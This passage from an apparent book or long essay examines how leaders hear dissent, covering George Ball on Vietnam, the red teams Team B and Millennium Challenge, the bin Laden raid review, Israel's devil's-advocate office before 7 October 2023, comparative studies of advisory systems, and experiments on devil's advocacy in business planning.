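Ball produced a serious objection in October 1964, and from early 1965 Johnson was reading his papers and arguing with him about them. Ball's case against the war therefore failed mainly when the President had to weigh it. Johnson's questions on 21 July and the extra session he called to hear Ball out make it look as if he was seriously weighing the case. But he had told Vance five days earlier what he intended to do, and even before then Bundy had advised him to reject Ball's proposal.

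If Bator is right, the debate also left out the consideration that mattered most to Johnson. Ball included national politics as a heading on 21 July, but under it Valenti recorded only a remark that great captains are not afraid of a tactical withdrawal. Nobody in the notes asks what leaving Vietnam would do to Medicare or the voting rights bill. An adviser who knew Congress well might have disputed Johnson's estimate of the votes, as Logevall did decades later, but Johnson would first have had to admit that he was considering them.

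## Case histories: red teams and devil's-advocate offices in intelligence and war

George Ball argued against the Vietnam War while doing his ordinary job, and the officials he argued against could block his papers. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have sometimes given the job of objecting to a separate team. Four such teams have become well known: an outside panel that assessed Soviet strength in 1976, the opposing force in an American war game in 2002, a team that carried out a late review before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, and an Israeli office whose head reportedly warned about Hamas in September 2023.

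### Team B

In the mid-1970s several American strategists accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted a rival team to write its own estimate from the same secret material. William Colby, the agency's director, refused. George H. W. Bush, who replaced him in 1976, agreed and set up three outside teams. Two studied Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard historian of Russia Richard Pipes, studied what the Soviet leaders wanted and became known as Team B.

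Pipes's team said in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies had. Paul Nitze, Truman's former strategist, was one of its advisers. The team argued that CIA analysts had counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet planners thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded from Soviet military writings that Moscow wanted superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war.

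The CIA's analysts and Team B met at agency headquarters in November 1976. Anne Hessing Cahn's *Killing Detente* (1998) describes a mismatch between the agency's young analysts and Team B's veterans, which one participant compared to a high-school team playing the Washington Redskins. George had wanted a custodian to help advocates with few resources, and in this debate the official analysts needed that help.

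Many of Team B's claims turned out to be wrong. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that. It thought the Soviet economy put little limit on military spending, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that this spending had grown much more slowly since 1976 than the agency had believed. Its reasoning was worst on submarines. Team B found no evidence that the Soviets had a way of detecting American submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway, which made the claim hard to disprove.

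Pipes argued in *Commentary* in 1986 that Team B had been right about Soviet doctrine. Warsaw Pact war plans that became public after the Cold War show preparations to use nuclear weapons on a large scale in Europe. This supports the claim that Soviet officers planned to fight a nuclear war, but they may not have expected to win it, and NATO had nuclear plans too. Team B's complaint about method was reasonable. Before Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel's staff had made a mistake similar to the one Team B criticized.

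The official estimate of December 1976 was gloomier than earlier ones, though participants disagree about how much Team B influenced it. The team's views leaked to the public around the time Jimmy Carter took office, and Ronald Reagan later appointed several members to his administration. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that the members represented only one part of the range of opinion. Nobody had set up a team to argue that the CIA was overestimating the Soviets. Such a team might have been more accurate, because the CIA found in 1989 that its estimates since 1974 had exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces.

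### Millennium Challenge

Joint Forces Command, an American headquarters that tested new ways of fighting, ran the war game Millennium Challenge in the summer of 2002. Congress had ordered the exercise, which cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. The command wanted to try out ideas for using better information to defeat an enemy quickly. It put Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, in command of the forces of an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that Van Riper's side could win.

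Van Riper expected the Americans to listen to his radio traffic, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When they issued an ultimatum, he struck first with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation he sank at least sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier, within minutes. The controllers restored the fleet and restarted the game. They told Van Riper's side to leave air-defence radars where the Americans could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at some of the aircraft bringing in troops. When he found that his staff were getting orders that contradicted his own, he stopped commanding. The *Army Times* soon reported his complaints.

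General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart by arguing that if the American side was destroyed on the first day, the command would get nothing from the remaining two weeks. This is a good reason for refloating the ships, but it doesn't justify the later restrictions. The command admitted in its final report that the controllers had constrained the opposing force until the outcome was scripted and an American victory was certain. Officials had nevertheless presented the exercise as support for their new ideas.

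Sinking the fleet once in a simulation doesn't prove that the real fleet would have sunk. Van Riper may have been lucky, or the computer may have simulated the ships' defences badly. The controllers could have found out more by replaying the opening several times with both sides free to change their tactics. But Joint Forces Command controlled the rules and was testing its own ideas.

### The review before the bin Laden raid

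By April 2011 CIA analysts had spent months studying a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where they thought bin Laden might be living, but they had no photograph of him there. Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, had served on the staff of the commission that investigated the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons. He asked for a review by analysts who hadn't worked on the bin Laden case. According to Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012), he warned the White House that it wouldn't want a later commission to find that nobody had tested the case. So the review was partly meant to protect the officials if the raid went wrong.

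The reviewers had about two days. They looked for other explanations of the evidence, such as a different fugitive or a criminal in hiding, and found none that fitted better than bin Laden. But they were less confident than the CIA team, and their lowest estimate of the chance that he was there was about 40%. Leiter reported this to President Barack Obama and his senior advisers on 28 April. According to Bergen, Leiter added that even 40% was far better than anything they had had in ten years.

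Obama had already heard other estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound. The CIA's lead analyst put it at about 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and told the President that the circumstantial evidence for Iraqi weapons had been stronger. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), Obama cut the discussion short by calling it "a flip of the coin". In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue that Obama would have done better to combine the analysts' estimates than to treat their disagreement as a reason to fall back on fifty-fifty.

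The review could have stopped the raid only if Obama needed odds somewhere between 40% and 95%, since if he was willing to send the helicopters at 40%, he would also send them at 95%. He approved the raid the next morning, and bin Laden was there, but that is little evidence of whose estimate was best. An estimate of 95% gave bin Laden's presence only a little over twice the probability that an estimate of 40% did, and a forecaster can be right once by luck.

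### Israel's devil's-advocate office

Before the Arab attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war without the mobile air defences it needed to retake most of Sinai. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the analysts ignored information that Egypt aimed only to hold the banks of the Suez Canal and wait for a ceasefire. After the war, military intelligence created an office to challenge its own assessments. The office is called Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is true".

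The Cipher Brief's opinion article *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024) traces the devil's advocate office to the Agranat Commission, which investigated the surprise attack of 1973. According to Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, the commission mainly wanted the prime minister to have his own intelligence adviser, and wanted the foreign ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to produce rival analyses. Military intelligence resisted losing its leading position, and most of these changes did not last. Israel therefore kept a devil's advocate inside military intelligence, whose judgement it was supposed to challenge, with little competition from outside.

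The office also shrank. Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes that it lost officers, that its commander's rank fell, and that it had lost its relevance by October 2023. The Cipher Brief puts its staff at "only a handful".

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostages, according to Ynetnews. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by Israel's Channel 12 that the unit's head, whom it does not name, had warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He argued that it would do so because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. He circulated notes on 21 and 26 September, and made the same case at an annual assessment session on the 26th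 and at a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

Channel 12's source was a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had done his job. He wrote that the notes went to all decision-makers in the army and the government, but that doesn't show who read them. The warning was also fairly general. A "confrontation" could have meant another round of rocket fire, and the quoted passages give no date, place or method.

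More specific warnings came from "Vav", a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. The army had obtained a Hamas invasion plan, code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. On 19 September 2023 Unit 8200 issued a dossier on Hamas exercises for raiding Israeli towns and bases. In the last days before the attack, Vav e-mailed several officers a warning that "the sword is coming". Fabian reports in *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF* that one of them, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, dismissed her warnings as "completely imaginary". Vav's job didn't entitle her to a hearing. The devil's advocate could get one, but the published parts of his letter don't mention the invasion plan. A note that combined his argument with her evidence would have been harder to dismiss.

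It might still have failed. Stein, in *Bringing Politics Back In*, argues that the belief that Hamas did not want a war suited Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition, which was mainly interested in the West Bank, so he had no incentive to question it. Two intelligence agencies had warned him in the summer of 2023 that Israel's enemies saw its domestic quarrels as weakness. He discounted this and signalled that he expected any future warning of war to be backed by detailed information. A general argument about Saudi diplomacy could hardly have met that demand. Stein concludes that no organisational reform can remove such political causes.

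Analysts also disagree about how much Israel knew. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, think the army had plenty of warning and its leaders refused to heed it. Roll mentions that warning too, but also reports serious gaps in collection, which a devil's advocate can only ask others to fill. In May 2023, for example, the intelligence officer of Israel's southern command complained that Unit 8200 was directing too little effort at Gaza, but nobody corrected this.

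The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published parts of their own review in February 2025. In Roll's summary, the army found that its intelligence officers believed Hamas's leader wanted quiet and did not use contrary information to test that belief. Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, reports the army's view that the surprise was worse than in 1973. A committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, later reviewed 25 internal inquiries and, according to Ynetnews, found long-standing structural and cultural failures. But the army's first inquiries had not covered how it had handled intelligence about Hamas's attack plans since 2018. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack* (2025) reports that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave that question to a new panel under Roni Numa, another retired general. According to Srugim's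 *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* (2026), Oren Solomon, who had led one of the earlier inquiry teams, complained in October 2026 that Numa's panel had published nothing in ten months, and he suspected political reasons.

On 4 October 2026 Zamir held a conference to conclude the army's investigations. He gave Vav a certificate of appreciation and told commanders not to allow "a culture of pleasing". *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military* (Fabian, 2026) lists the lessons the army presented, including making warnings the core mission of military intelligence. Neither this list nor Roll's summary of the 2025 findings mentions the devil's-advocate office, so the public case that the office warned of the attack still depends on the officer's letter.

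Some intelligence officers don't seem to regard Ipcha Mistabra as a working channel for dissent. Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of reservists complained to the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, that the army has built no structured system for hearing dissenting voices since the attack. They asked for a critical oversight body within the army, which seems close to what Ipcha Mistabra was meant to be.

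### What practitioners ask for

Micah Zenko, a scholar of American security policy, interviewed more than 200 people who had worked on or with red teams for his book *Red Team* (2015), which covers Millennium Challenge and the bin Laden review. His most important condition is that the boss must want the exercise, because staff who resent a red team can withhold information or people from it. The team should be far enough outside the organisation to be independent but know it well enough to be useful. Its members should be sceptical and tactful, and they should vary their methods to avoid becoming predictable. The organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. Zenko also advises against using red teams too often, because constant challenges wear people out and disrupt their work.

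These conditions explain some of the differences between the cases. Leiter's reviewers had the President's attention and were new to the evidence. Van Riper knew his opponents' methods well, but the people who had hired him changed the rules when he used that knowledge. The Israeli office had the right to circulate its views widely, but its declining rank suggests that it no longer had a strong sponsor.

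Team B had the support of the CIA's director, full access to secrets, independence from the agency and a single assignment, and it still got a lot wrong. Zenko's conditions help a team get a hearing, but they don't ensure that its members reason well. His advice to limit the use of red teams is also in tension with the idea of a permanent office. A team that meets once can't warn about something that happens ten years later. But if a permanent office objects every week, officials may get as used to its objections as Johnson was to Ball's.

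Most of Zenko's evidence comes from the experience of people who work on red teams. They know a great deal about why their advice was ignored, but they may be less reliable judges of whether it was sound.

### Famous failures and forgotten warnings

People study the office's two warning notes from September 2023 because Hamas attacked in October. Without the attack, Channel 12 would have had no story. To judge the office fairly, one would need to know how often it had contradicted the prevailing view since 1973 and how often it had been right, but the press accounts don't give those numbers. The notes also competed with other warnings in 2023. Bar counts four earlier strategic warnings from military intelligence and the domestic security service, and describes them as pointing to a war on several fronts coordinated by Iran.

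A warning can also look false because it worked. According to some press reports, Hamas first planned its attack for the eve of Passover in 2023 and called it off when it noticed changes in Israel's deployments. If this is true, the army recorded a false alarm when it had in fact prevented an attack.

How often an office can be wrong before it is reasonable to ignore it depends on what a response costs and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose the office sends $n$ false warnings for every true one, and nothing distinguishes the latest from the others. The chance that it is true is then $1/(n+1)$. If responding costs $C$ and would prevent damage $D$ in a real attack, ignoring the warning becomes reasonable when

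$$\frac{D}{n+1} < C, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{D}{C} - 1$$

The figures below are invented, for an attack that would do 1,000 units of damage to an unprepared country.

| Response | Cost | Damage prevented | Ignoring is reasonable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have new analysts examine the evidence | 1 | 100 | 99 false warnings per true one |
| Reinforce the border for two weeks | 20 | 500 | 24 false warnings per true one |
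| Call up the reserves | 200 | 800 | 3 false warnings per true one |

On these figures, a warning from an office that is wrong nine times out of ten justifies reinforcing the border but not calling up the reserves. A principal could reasonably refuse to have someone check the warning only if the office were wrong more than 99% of the time. In practice, false alarms also make people less ready to respond to the next warning, which adds to the harm they do.

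In the calculation, a warning is a sign that the office has noticed something. But a devil's advocate has to object whether or not he has noticed anything, so his objection alone is as uninformative as the advice of Krishna and Morgan's extremists. Richard Betts wrote in 1978 that a permanent devil's advocate would usually be wrong. The advocate's record then mostly measures how often the prevailing view is wrong, which may not be often. The principal has to read the argument and check it for a fact or possibility that the other analysts have missed, though a busy minister will be tempted to go by the record instead.

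An office could state with each objection how likely it really thinks the danger is, and keep a record of its past estimates and what happened afterwards. Leiter's reviewers gave such estimates in 2011. After enough cases, a principal could tell which objections the office believed and which it only felt obliged to make.

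## Comparative studies of advisory systems across leaders and countries

To learn whether bad meetings make disasters more likely, researchers have to examine many decisions, including ones that turned out well, because a historian who starts from a disaster can usually find a bad meeting behind it. A few psychologists and political scientists have tried this, first with American presidents and later with leaders around the world.

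### Scoring presidents' decisions

Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined 19 crises that American presidents faced after the Second World War. They used histories of each crisis to count how many of seven faults the decision process showed, such as overlooking alternatives or failing to examine the risks of the preferred choice. Outside experts rated each crisis's outcome for American interests and for international tension. Crises with more faults tended to have worse outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.6 on each measure. With only 19 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

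Outside experts rated the outcomes, so the researchers couldn't adjust the ratings to suit their theory. Hindsight could still affect the count of faults, because historians also know how a crisis ended. They have more reason to look for an unasked question, such as the one about the bombers at the Bay of Pigs, when a decision failed than when it succeeded. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, David Welch (1989) used newer evidence on the Cuban missile crisis to argue that Kennedy's advisers had shown several of the seven faults despite the good result. Herek and his colleagues rejected his reading. Scholars disagree about the score of even this well-documented crisis, so the other 18 scores can't be very secure either.

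Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow (2010), in *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the approach to 39 decisions by nine administrations. They too found that better-organised groups, which handled information better, tended to get better results. Leaders' psychological traits, estimated from their public words, were related to how well the groups worked. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) covers every American case in a standard catalogue of international crises and controls for factors such as the difference in power between the two sides. Advisory structure, leaders' traits and the political context were still related to how severely the United States used force. But the severity of force is a poor measure of judgement, since a good debate can end in a justified war.

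John Burke and Fred Greenstein (1989) compared just two decisions in *How Presidents Test Reality*: Eisenhower's refusal to rescue the French in Indochina in 1954 and Johnson's escalation in Vietnam in 1965. Eisenhower combined regular meetings of the National Security Council with informal advice, and his advisers argued in front of him. Johnson's advisers disagreed too, but they seldom had to answer each other's arguments directly. Burke and Greenstein therefore thought that Eisenhower was better served. But the two presidents also differed in experience and circumstances. Eisenhower had commanded armies, and he had no large American force in Vietnam to withdraw, whereas Johnson already had more than 20,000 troops there at the start of 1965. In February 1965 Eisenhower, by then retired, advised Johnson to keep bombing the North and to send several divisions if necessary. He might have advised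 otherwise with his old staff around him, but the situation may have changed so much that the staff would have made no difference.

### Integrated, siloed and fragmented institutions

Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, asks why states start conflicts that they go on to lose. Most earlier work on the subject was about Washington, and some scholars thought that bureaucracies affected foreign policy in ways too peculiar to each case to allow general conclusions. Jost cites Burke and Greenstein as an example of this view and rejects it. He compares "national security institutions", by which he means the formal and informal rules that govern how diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers advise the leader. Three types matter in his account:

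- In **integrated** institutions, the agencies advise the leader together and have access to each other's information.
- In **siloed** institutions, each agency reports to the leader but cannot check what the others tell him.
- In **fragmented** institutions, the leader keeps the agencies out of his decisions, so officials have little reason to look for information he might need.

He spends little time on a fourth type, the dictatorial, because it is so rare, according to Mastro (2025) in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*.

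Integrated institutions resemble George's multiple advocacy, though they don't require a neutral manager. Agencies that see each other's reports can expose each other's mistakes. They also learn which of their own facts matter. For example, a diplomat who doesn't know about a planned offensive can't know that the prime minister needs to hear how foreign governments would react to it.

Fragmented institutions deprive the leader of facts and also encourage officials to tell him what he already believes. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost describes officials in such a system trying to find out what the boss thinks, looking for information that confirms it, and otherwise writing reports so bland that they are safe whatever happens. He says leaders don't discount these reports enough, because people like good news about themselves. The sceptical principals in economists'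 models would discount them, and so would be no worse off than if they had decided alone.

### How to count a miscalculation

According to Mastro's review, Jost's data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Because miscalculation can't be observed directly, Jost tests statistically whether leaders who started international crises achieved their goals. By Jost's count, states fell short in over half of the crises they initiated. Institutional design predicted performance better than regime type did, and leaders with integrated institutions did better than the others. Mastro's review doesn't include the size of that advantage, so a president couldn't use it to estimate how much reforming his advisory system would help.

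A leader can fail to reach a goal without having miscalculated. Suppose he correctly believes that a confrontation has a 40% chance of winning him something worth 10, and that he will lose 3 whatever happens. His expected gain of 4 exceeds the loss of 3, so the gamble is reasonable on his own terms, but he will fail 60% of the time. The high overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement. Jost partly agrees. He told ChinaTalk that a single outcome is a poor guide to the quality of a decision and that one should look for patterns over time, because somebody who keeps betting on a 5% chance will eventually lose.

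Studying many crises averages out luck but not differences in ambition. A government with modest goals will achieve them more often than one with ambitious goals. If cautious governments also tend to have integrated institutions, researchers will credit the institutions with successes that came from caution.

Comparing integrated institutions with all others also mixes the benefit of the leader hearing from more agencies with the benefit of those agencies checking each other. Only the checking is structured disagreement. Comparing integrated institutions with siloed ones would better isolate the effect of checking, because agencies can reach the leader in both.

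### What the country cases add

The book opens with four conflicts in which, on Jost's account, officials had doubts or information that institutions kept from reaching the leader effectively.

| Conflict | What the leader believed | What some officials thought or found |
|---|---|---|
| India's outposts on the Chinese border, 1961 | China was unlikely to retaliate | Chinese deployments made the outposts impossible to hold |
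| American escalation in Vietnam, 1965 | Escalation was the last, best hope of winning | In several war games, it failed to make the North stop supporting the insurgency |
| China's ambush of Soviet troops, 1969 | Moscow would ease the tension | The Soviet threat might be less severe, and there were alternatives to fighting |
| Pakistan's incursion at Kargil in Kashmir, 1999 | Foreign governments would not respond strongly | Foreign governments were unlikely to tolerate it |

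China is the best comparison because Mao Zedong led it under two advisory systems. In the spring of 1962 he learned that Chiang Kai-shek was preparing to invade from Taiwan. According to ChinaTalk, diplomats and officers spoke fairly candidly in meetings about the threat. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support, and asked the United States through a channel in Warsaw. The reply, which Kennedy had personally approved, confirmed their suspicion. China mobilised openly but did not attack.

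By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had destroyed most of the links between Mao and his foreign-policy officials. He ordered the ambush in March, expecting the Soviets to back down. They escalated instead, and by autumn were making veiled nuclear threats. Available Soviet records contain no sign that the Soviets had been about to attack before the ambush.

Mao's temperament can't explain the difference between 1962 and 1969 unless it had changed. Jost's interviewer suggested that the disaster of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation, had made him more careful in 1962. The problems were also different, since in 1962 Mao was responding to someone else's preparations and in 1969 he struck first. Jost also lists as a success Eisenhower's handling of the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, which began when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. George had counted the same crisis in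 favour of multiple advocacy. Responding sensibly to a threat, as Mao did in 1962 and Eisenhower did in 1958, is not quite the same skill as knowing when to start a conflict.

Pakistan best illustrates what checking might add. In the 1990s a cabinet committee let diplomats, officers and intelligence officials speak to the prime minister, but below that level they had few ways to share information with each other. Mastro recounts Jost's argument that Nawaz Sharif approved the Kargil operation without the means to examine the military's advice critically. India had made a similar mistake in 1962, when Jawaharlal Nehru preferred his civilian advisers and marginalised defence officials. In the late 1990s India created a National Security Council, which Jost credits with helping it avoid missteps in its 2001–02 crisis with Pakistan. But by then both countries had nuclear weapons, which gave their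 leaders another reason to be careful.

Deng Xiaoping's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 fits the theory less well. Deng wanted to teach Vietnam a lesson by displaying China's military strength, but heavy casualties and a slow advance exposed its weakness. According to ChinaTalk, he had probably learned about the poor state of his army by January, through informal channels, because people were afraid to speak in formal meetings. By then he had committed himself to the invasion. Jimmy Carter also advised him in person not to invade, and suggested massing forces on the border to draw Vietnamese troops north, but Deng went ahead anyway. A better advisory system might have brought him the bad news earlier, but he might not have acted on it.

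The Vietnam case raises the same doubt. Johnson moved his most important discussions from the National Security Council to small Tuesday lunches, and Jost thinks Johnson made decisions using a very narrow set of information. Jost also calls it a myth that George Ball got a real hearing in the spring of 1965. But if Betts is right that accurate warnings reached Johnson anyway, larger meetings would probably have changed little.

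### Why leaders turn down better advice

Jost (2024), in *An Institutional Theory of Miscalculation*, explains that many leaders do without integrated institutions, even if these work better, because they face a trade-off between good information and political security. Officials who sit in the important meetings and know what other agencies know can give better advice, but they can also do more damage if they turn against the leader. They may leak, criticise him in public, or help to remove him by force.

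Leaders therefore choose integrated institutions when they don't feel threatened by their own officials. A leader who does feel threatened will probably choose between the other two types based on whether his main problems are foreign or domestic. If he faces serious dangers abroad, he still needs expert advice, so he keeps the agencies reporting to him but separates them from each other. If his survival depends on domestic politics, he has less use for the agencies' advice and can shut them out.

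Johnson's fear of leaks and his domestic priorities fit this account. He later said that information from National Security Council meetings would "leak out like a sieve", while the Tuesday lunches never leaked. Mao feared that officials would abandon the revolution after his death. Pakistani prime ministers had to worry about coups. Sharif's fear of one was reasonable, but keeping the agencies apart did not protect him, and the army overthrew him a few months after Kargil.

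Jost's explanation is more pessimistic than those most advocates of structured disagreement offer. George wrote as if presidents needed a better-designed advisory system and an official to run it. Jost argues that some leaders understand the benefits of open debate but reject it because it would also strengthen people they fear. Training these leaders about groupthink would not help.

Mastro finds the argument convincing overall but thinks the case studies treat information as clearer than it was. Officials interpret the same evidence differently, even within the same agency. After a failure, a historian can look for the official who got it right, but the leader had to identify that official beforehand. Mastro adds that officials may lack the facts. She cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who thinks war depends on more variables than any leader or bureaucracy can take into account.

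She also points out that a leader can receive accurate information and still interpret it to fit what he already believes. Leaders tend to trust vivid personal impressions, such as those from meeting a rival face to face, while intelligence agencies tend to focus on what they are trained to measure, usually weapons and troops, so the two can see the same signals and disagree about what a rival intends. Integrated institutions might expose such a disagreement, but somebody would still have to settle it quickly. Mastro finds it unclear which kinds of bureaucracy can assemble information fastest in a crisis, or how much information is enough.

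### Carter's advisers

In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* (1988), Moens studied the first two years of the Carter administration because they had come close to George's design. His cases were the proposal for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of full relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. He found the design's basic principles sound, but it did not produce several options when the advisers largely agreed. In that situation, the custodian could improve the debate by joining it and arguing for something the others had left out.

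Moens concluded that George had been too strict in forbidding the custodian to argue for his own policies, conduct diplomacy or speak publicly. He attributed the breakdown of the Carter system more narrowly to its custodian, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who stopped respecting the free flow of information and the other advisers' right to take part. A custodian who argues his own case in front of everyone adds to the debate, but he can end it if he also controls which papers the president sees. A strong advocate may still find it hard to resist using that control, and four episodes from one administration can't settle how often that happens. Moens called his suggestions tentative and wanted further studies.

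He advised presidents to appoint advisers with a reasonable range of opinions, since a debate can't include views that no participant holds. But presidents may not want that range. *Foreign Policy Appointments* models a leader who, when choosing an appointee, anticipates what advice the appointee will give in a crisis and how voters will then judge the leader's performance.

### Leaders choose their own systems

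All of these comparisons are limited because leaders choose how they take advice. A careful leader may hold open debates and also make good decisions for other reasons. In an invented example, careful leaders succeed in 60% of their crises and careless leaders in 30%, whether or not they hold open debates. Each group faces 100 crises, and careful leaders hold open debates in 80 of them, while careless leaders do so in 20. A comparison that ignored the type of leader would find a 54% success rate with open debate and 36% without it.

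| | Successes with open debate | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful leaders | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Careless leaders | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| All leaders | 54 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that open debate raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

Schafer and Crichlow measured leaders' traits, which lets researchers compare similar leaders and so helps separate the leader's effect from that of the advisory process. But the traits were related to the quality of the process, which suggests that the two effects are in fact easy to confuse. Herek, Janis and Huth did not separate them, and 19 cases would hardly have been enough to do so. Burke and Greenstein discussed the presidents' personalities at length, but they could not isolate the effect of the advisory system with only two presidents and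 two decisions.

Jost goes furthest, because he has a theory of why leaders choose the systems they do. Researchers can use it to identify what else they need to hold constant, namely the leader's fear of his officials and his preoccupation with domestic politics. These might cause bad wars on their own. The political scientist Joseph Torigian has argued that Deng invaded Vietnam partly to show that he controlled the army. If so, political insecurity could have produced both the closed system and the invasion. Jost doubts Torigian's explanation, because Deng was so closely involved in planning the war that a failure would have hurt him. Alliances with the United States could also confound the comparison. Mastro notes that American allies are more likely to have integrated institutions, and an ally may also do better in a crisis because the United States is behind it.

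Jost's typology is less vulnerable to hindsight bias than a count of faults, because a coder can find out whether the foreign ministry had a seat on the defence council without knowing how any crisis ended. Informal arrangements require more judgement. Mastro, for example, describes Johnson's lunches as "siloed" in one sentence and calls the result "fragmentation" in the next, although the two types are supposed to fail in different ways.

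Inherited advisory systems would offer a fairer test because new leaders did not choose them, but leaders can change them quickly. Johnson, for example, inherited a foreign-policy apparatus that Jost considers reasonably good, but he was soon making his main decisions at lunch meetings.

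## Laboratory experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Leaders choose their own advisory systems, which makes it hard to tell what the systems contribute. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding which groups hear a dissenter, but their results seem to conflict. Management researchers have found that an assigned devil's advocate improves business plans, while social psychologists have found that assigned dissent does much less than sincere dissent and may even strengthen people's initial opinions.

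### Debating a business plan

Many of the early management experiments had little to do with planning. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, pointed out that much of the research used an artificial task in which people learn over many trials to predict a number from several imperfect clues. A participant might use written advice to forecast a company's sales, for example, but didn't have to produce a strategy or argue with colleagues. Schweiger and Finger's own results suggested that the order in which people received the material could also affect the outcome.

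The usual baseline in this research was the "expert" approach, which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as basing decisions on staff experts' analyses and proposals. In a 1990 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the laboratory results, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy had a clearer advantage over the expert approach than dialectical inquiry did.

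In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan ran an experiment that more closely resembled a real planning meeting. They had 120 business students analyse a company's situation in groups, with each group using one of three methods. In the dialectical inquiry groups, half the members drew up a plan and the other half a counter-plan. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members proposed a plan and the other half criticised it. The consensus groups discussed the case freely and tried to agree. Judges scored each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both kinds of debate produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions.

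Students in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more fully, and were more eager to keep working together than students in the other groups.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, this time with no difference between the two. Managers who had debated reported rethinking their assumptions more than those in consensus groups, but they accepted their group's decision less. With practice, managers using any of the three methods made better decisions in less time and reacted more favourably, so some of the initial discomfort may have come from unfamiliarity with the method.

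Debate also seems to do more than help the ablest member's view prevail. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with that of its individual members. Debating groups made better recommendations than their best member, while consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average member.

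Later experiments are less consistent. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a business case and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice. *Group strategic decision making* studied groups whose members took part online at different times. Groups using dialectical inquiry took longer than consensus groups and felt they had examined the problem more deeply, but their decisions were no better. As in 1986, the consensus groups were more willing to work together again.

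Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, got the opposite result for satisfaction. They used a computer game in which groups ran a company, because they distrusted judges' opinions of written plans. Both the students and the managers liked dialectical inquiry better than consensus and apparently found the debates exhilarating. The study was small, with only two groups of managers for each method. Chanin and Simko also counted higher spending on factories and research as a sign of better long-term planning, although a company can spend too much on either. They could have compared how much money the groups made in the game, but they didn't use that as their measure.

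Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed the 52 studies published since Mason's original 1969 paper. Case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. Fjermestad notes that managers led the process in the field studies, whereas the experiments, mostly on students, had no comparable leadership. A counter-plan may need somebody with authority to get the two sides to combine their ideas, as the Solarium teams refused to do so when Eisenhower left it to them.

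### The same words, sincere or assigned

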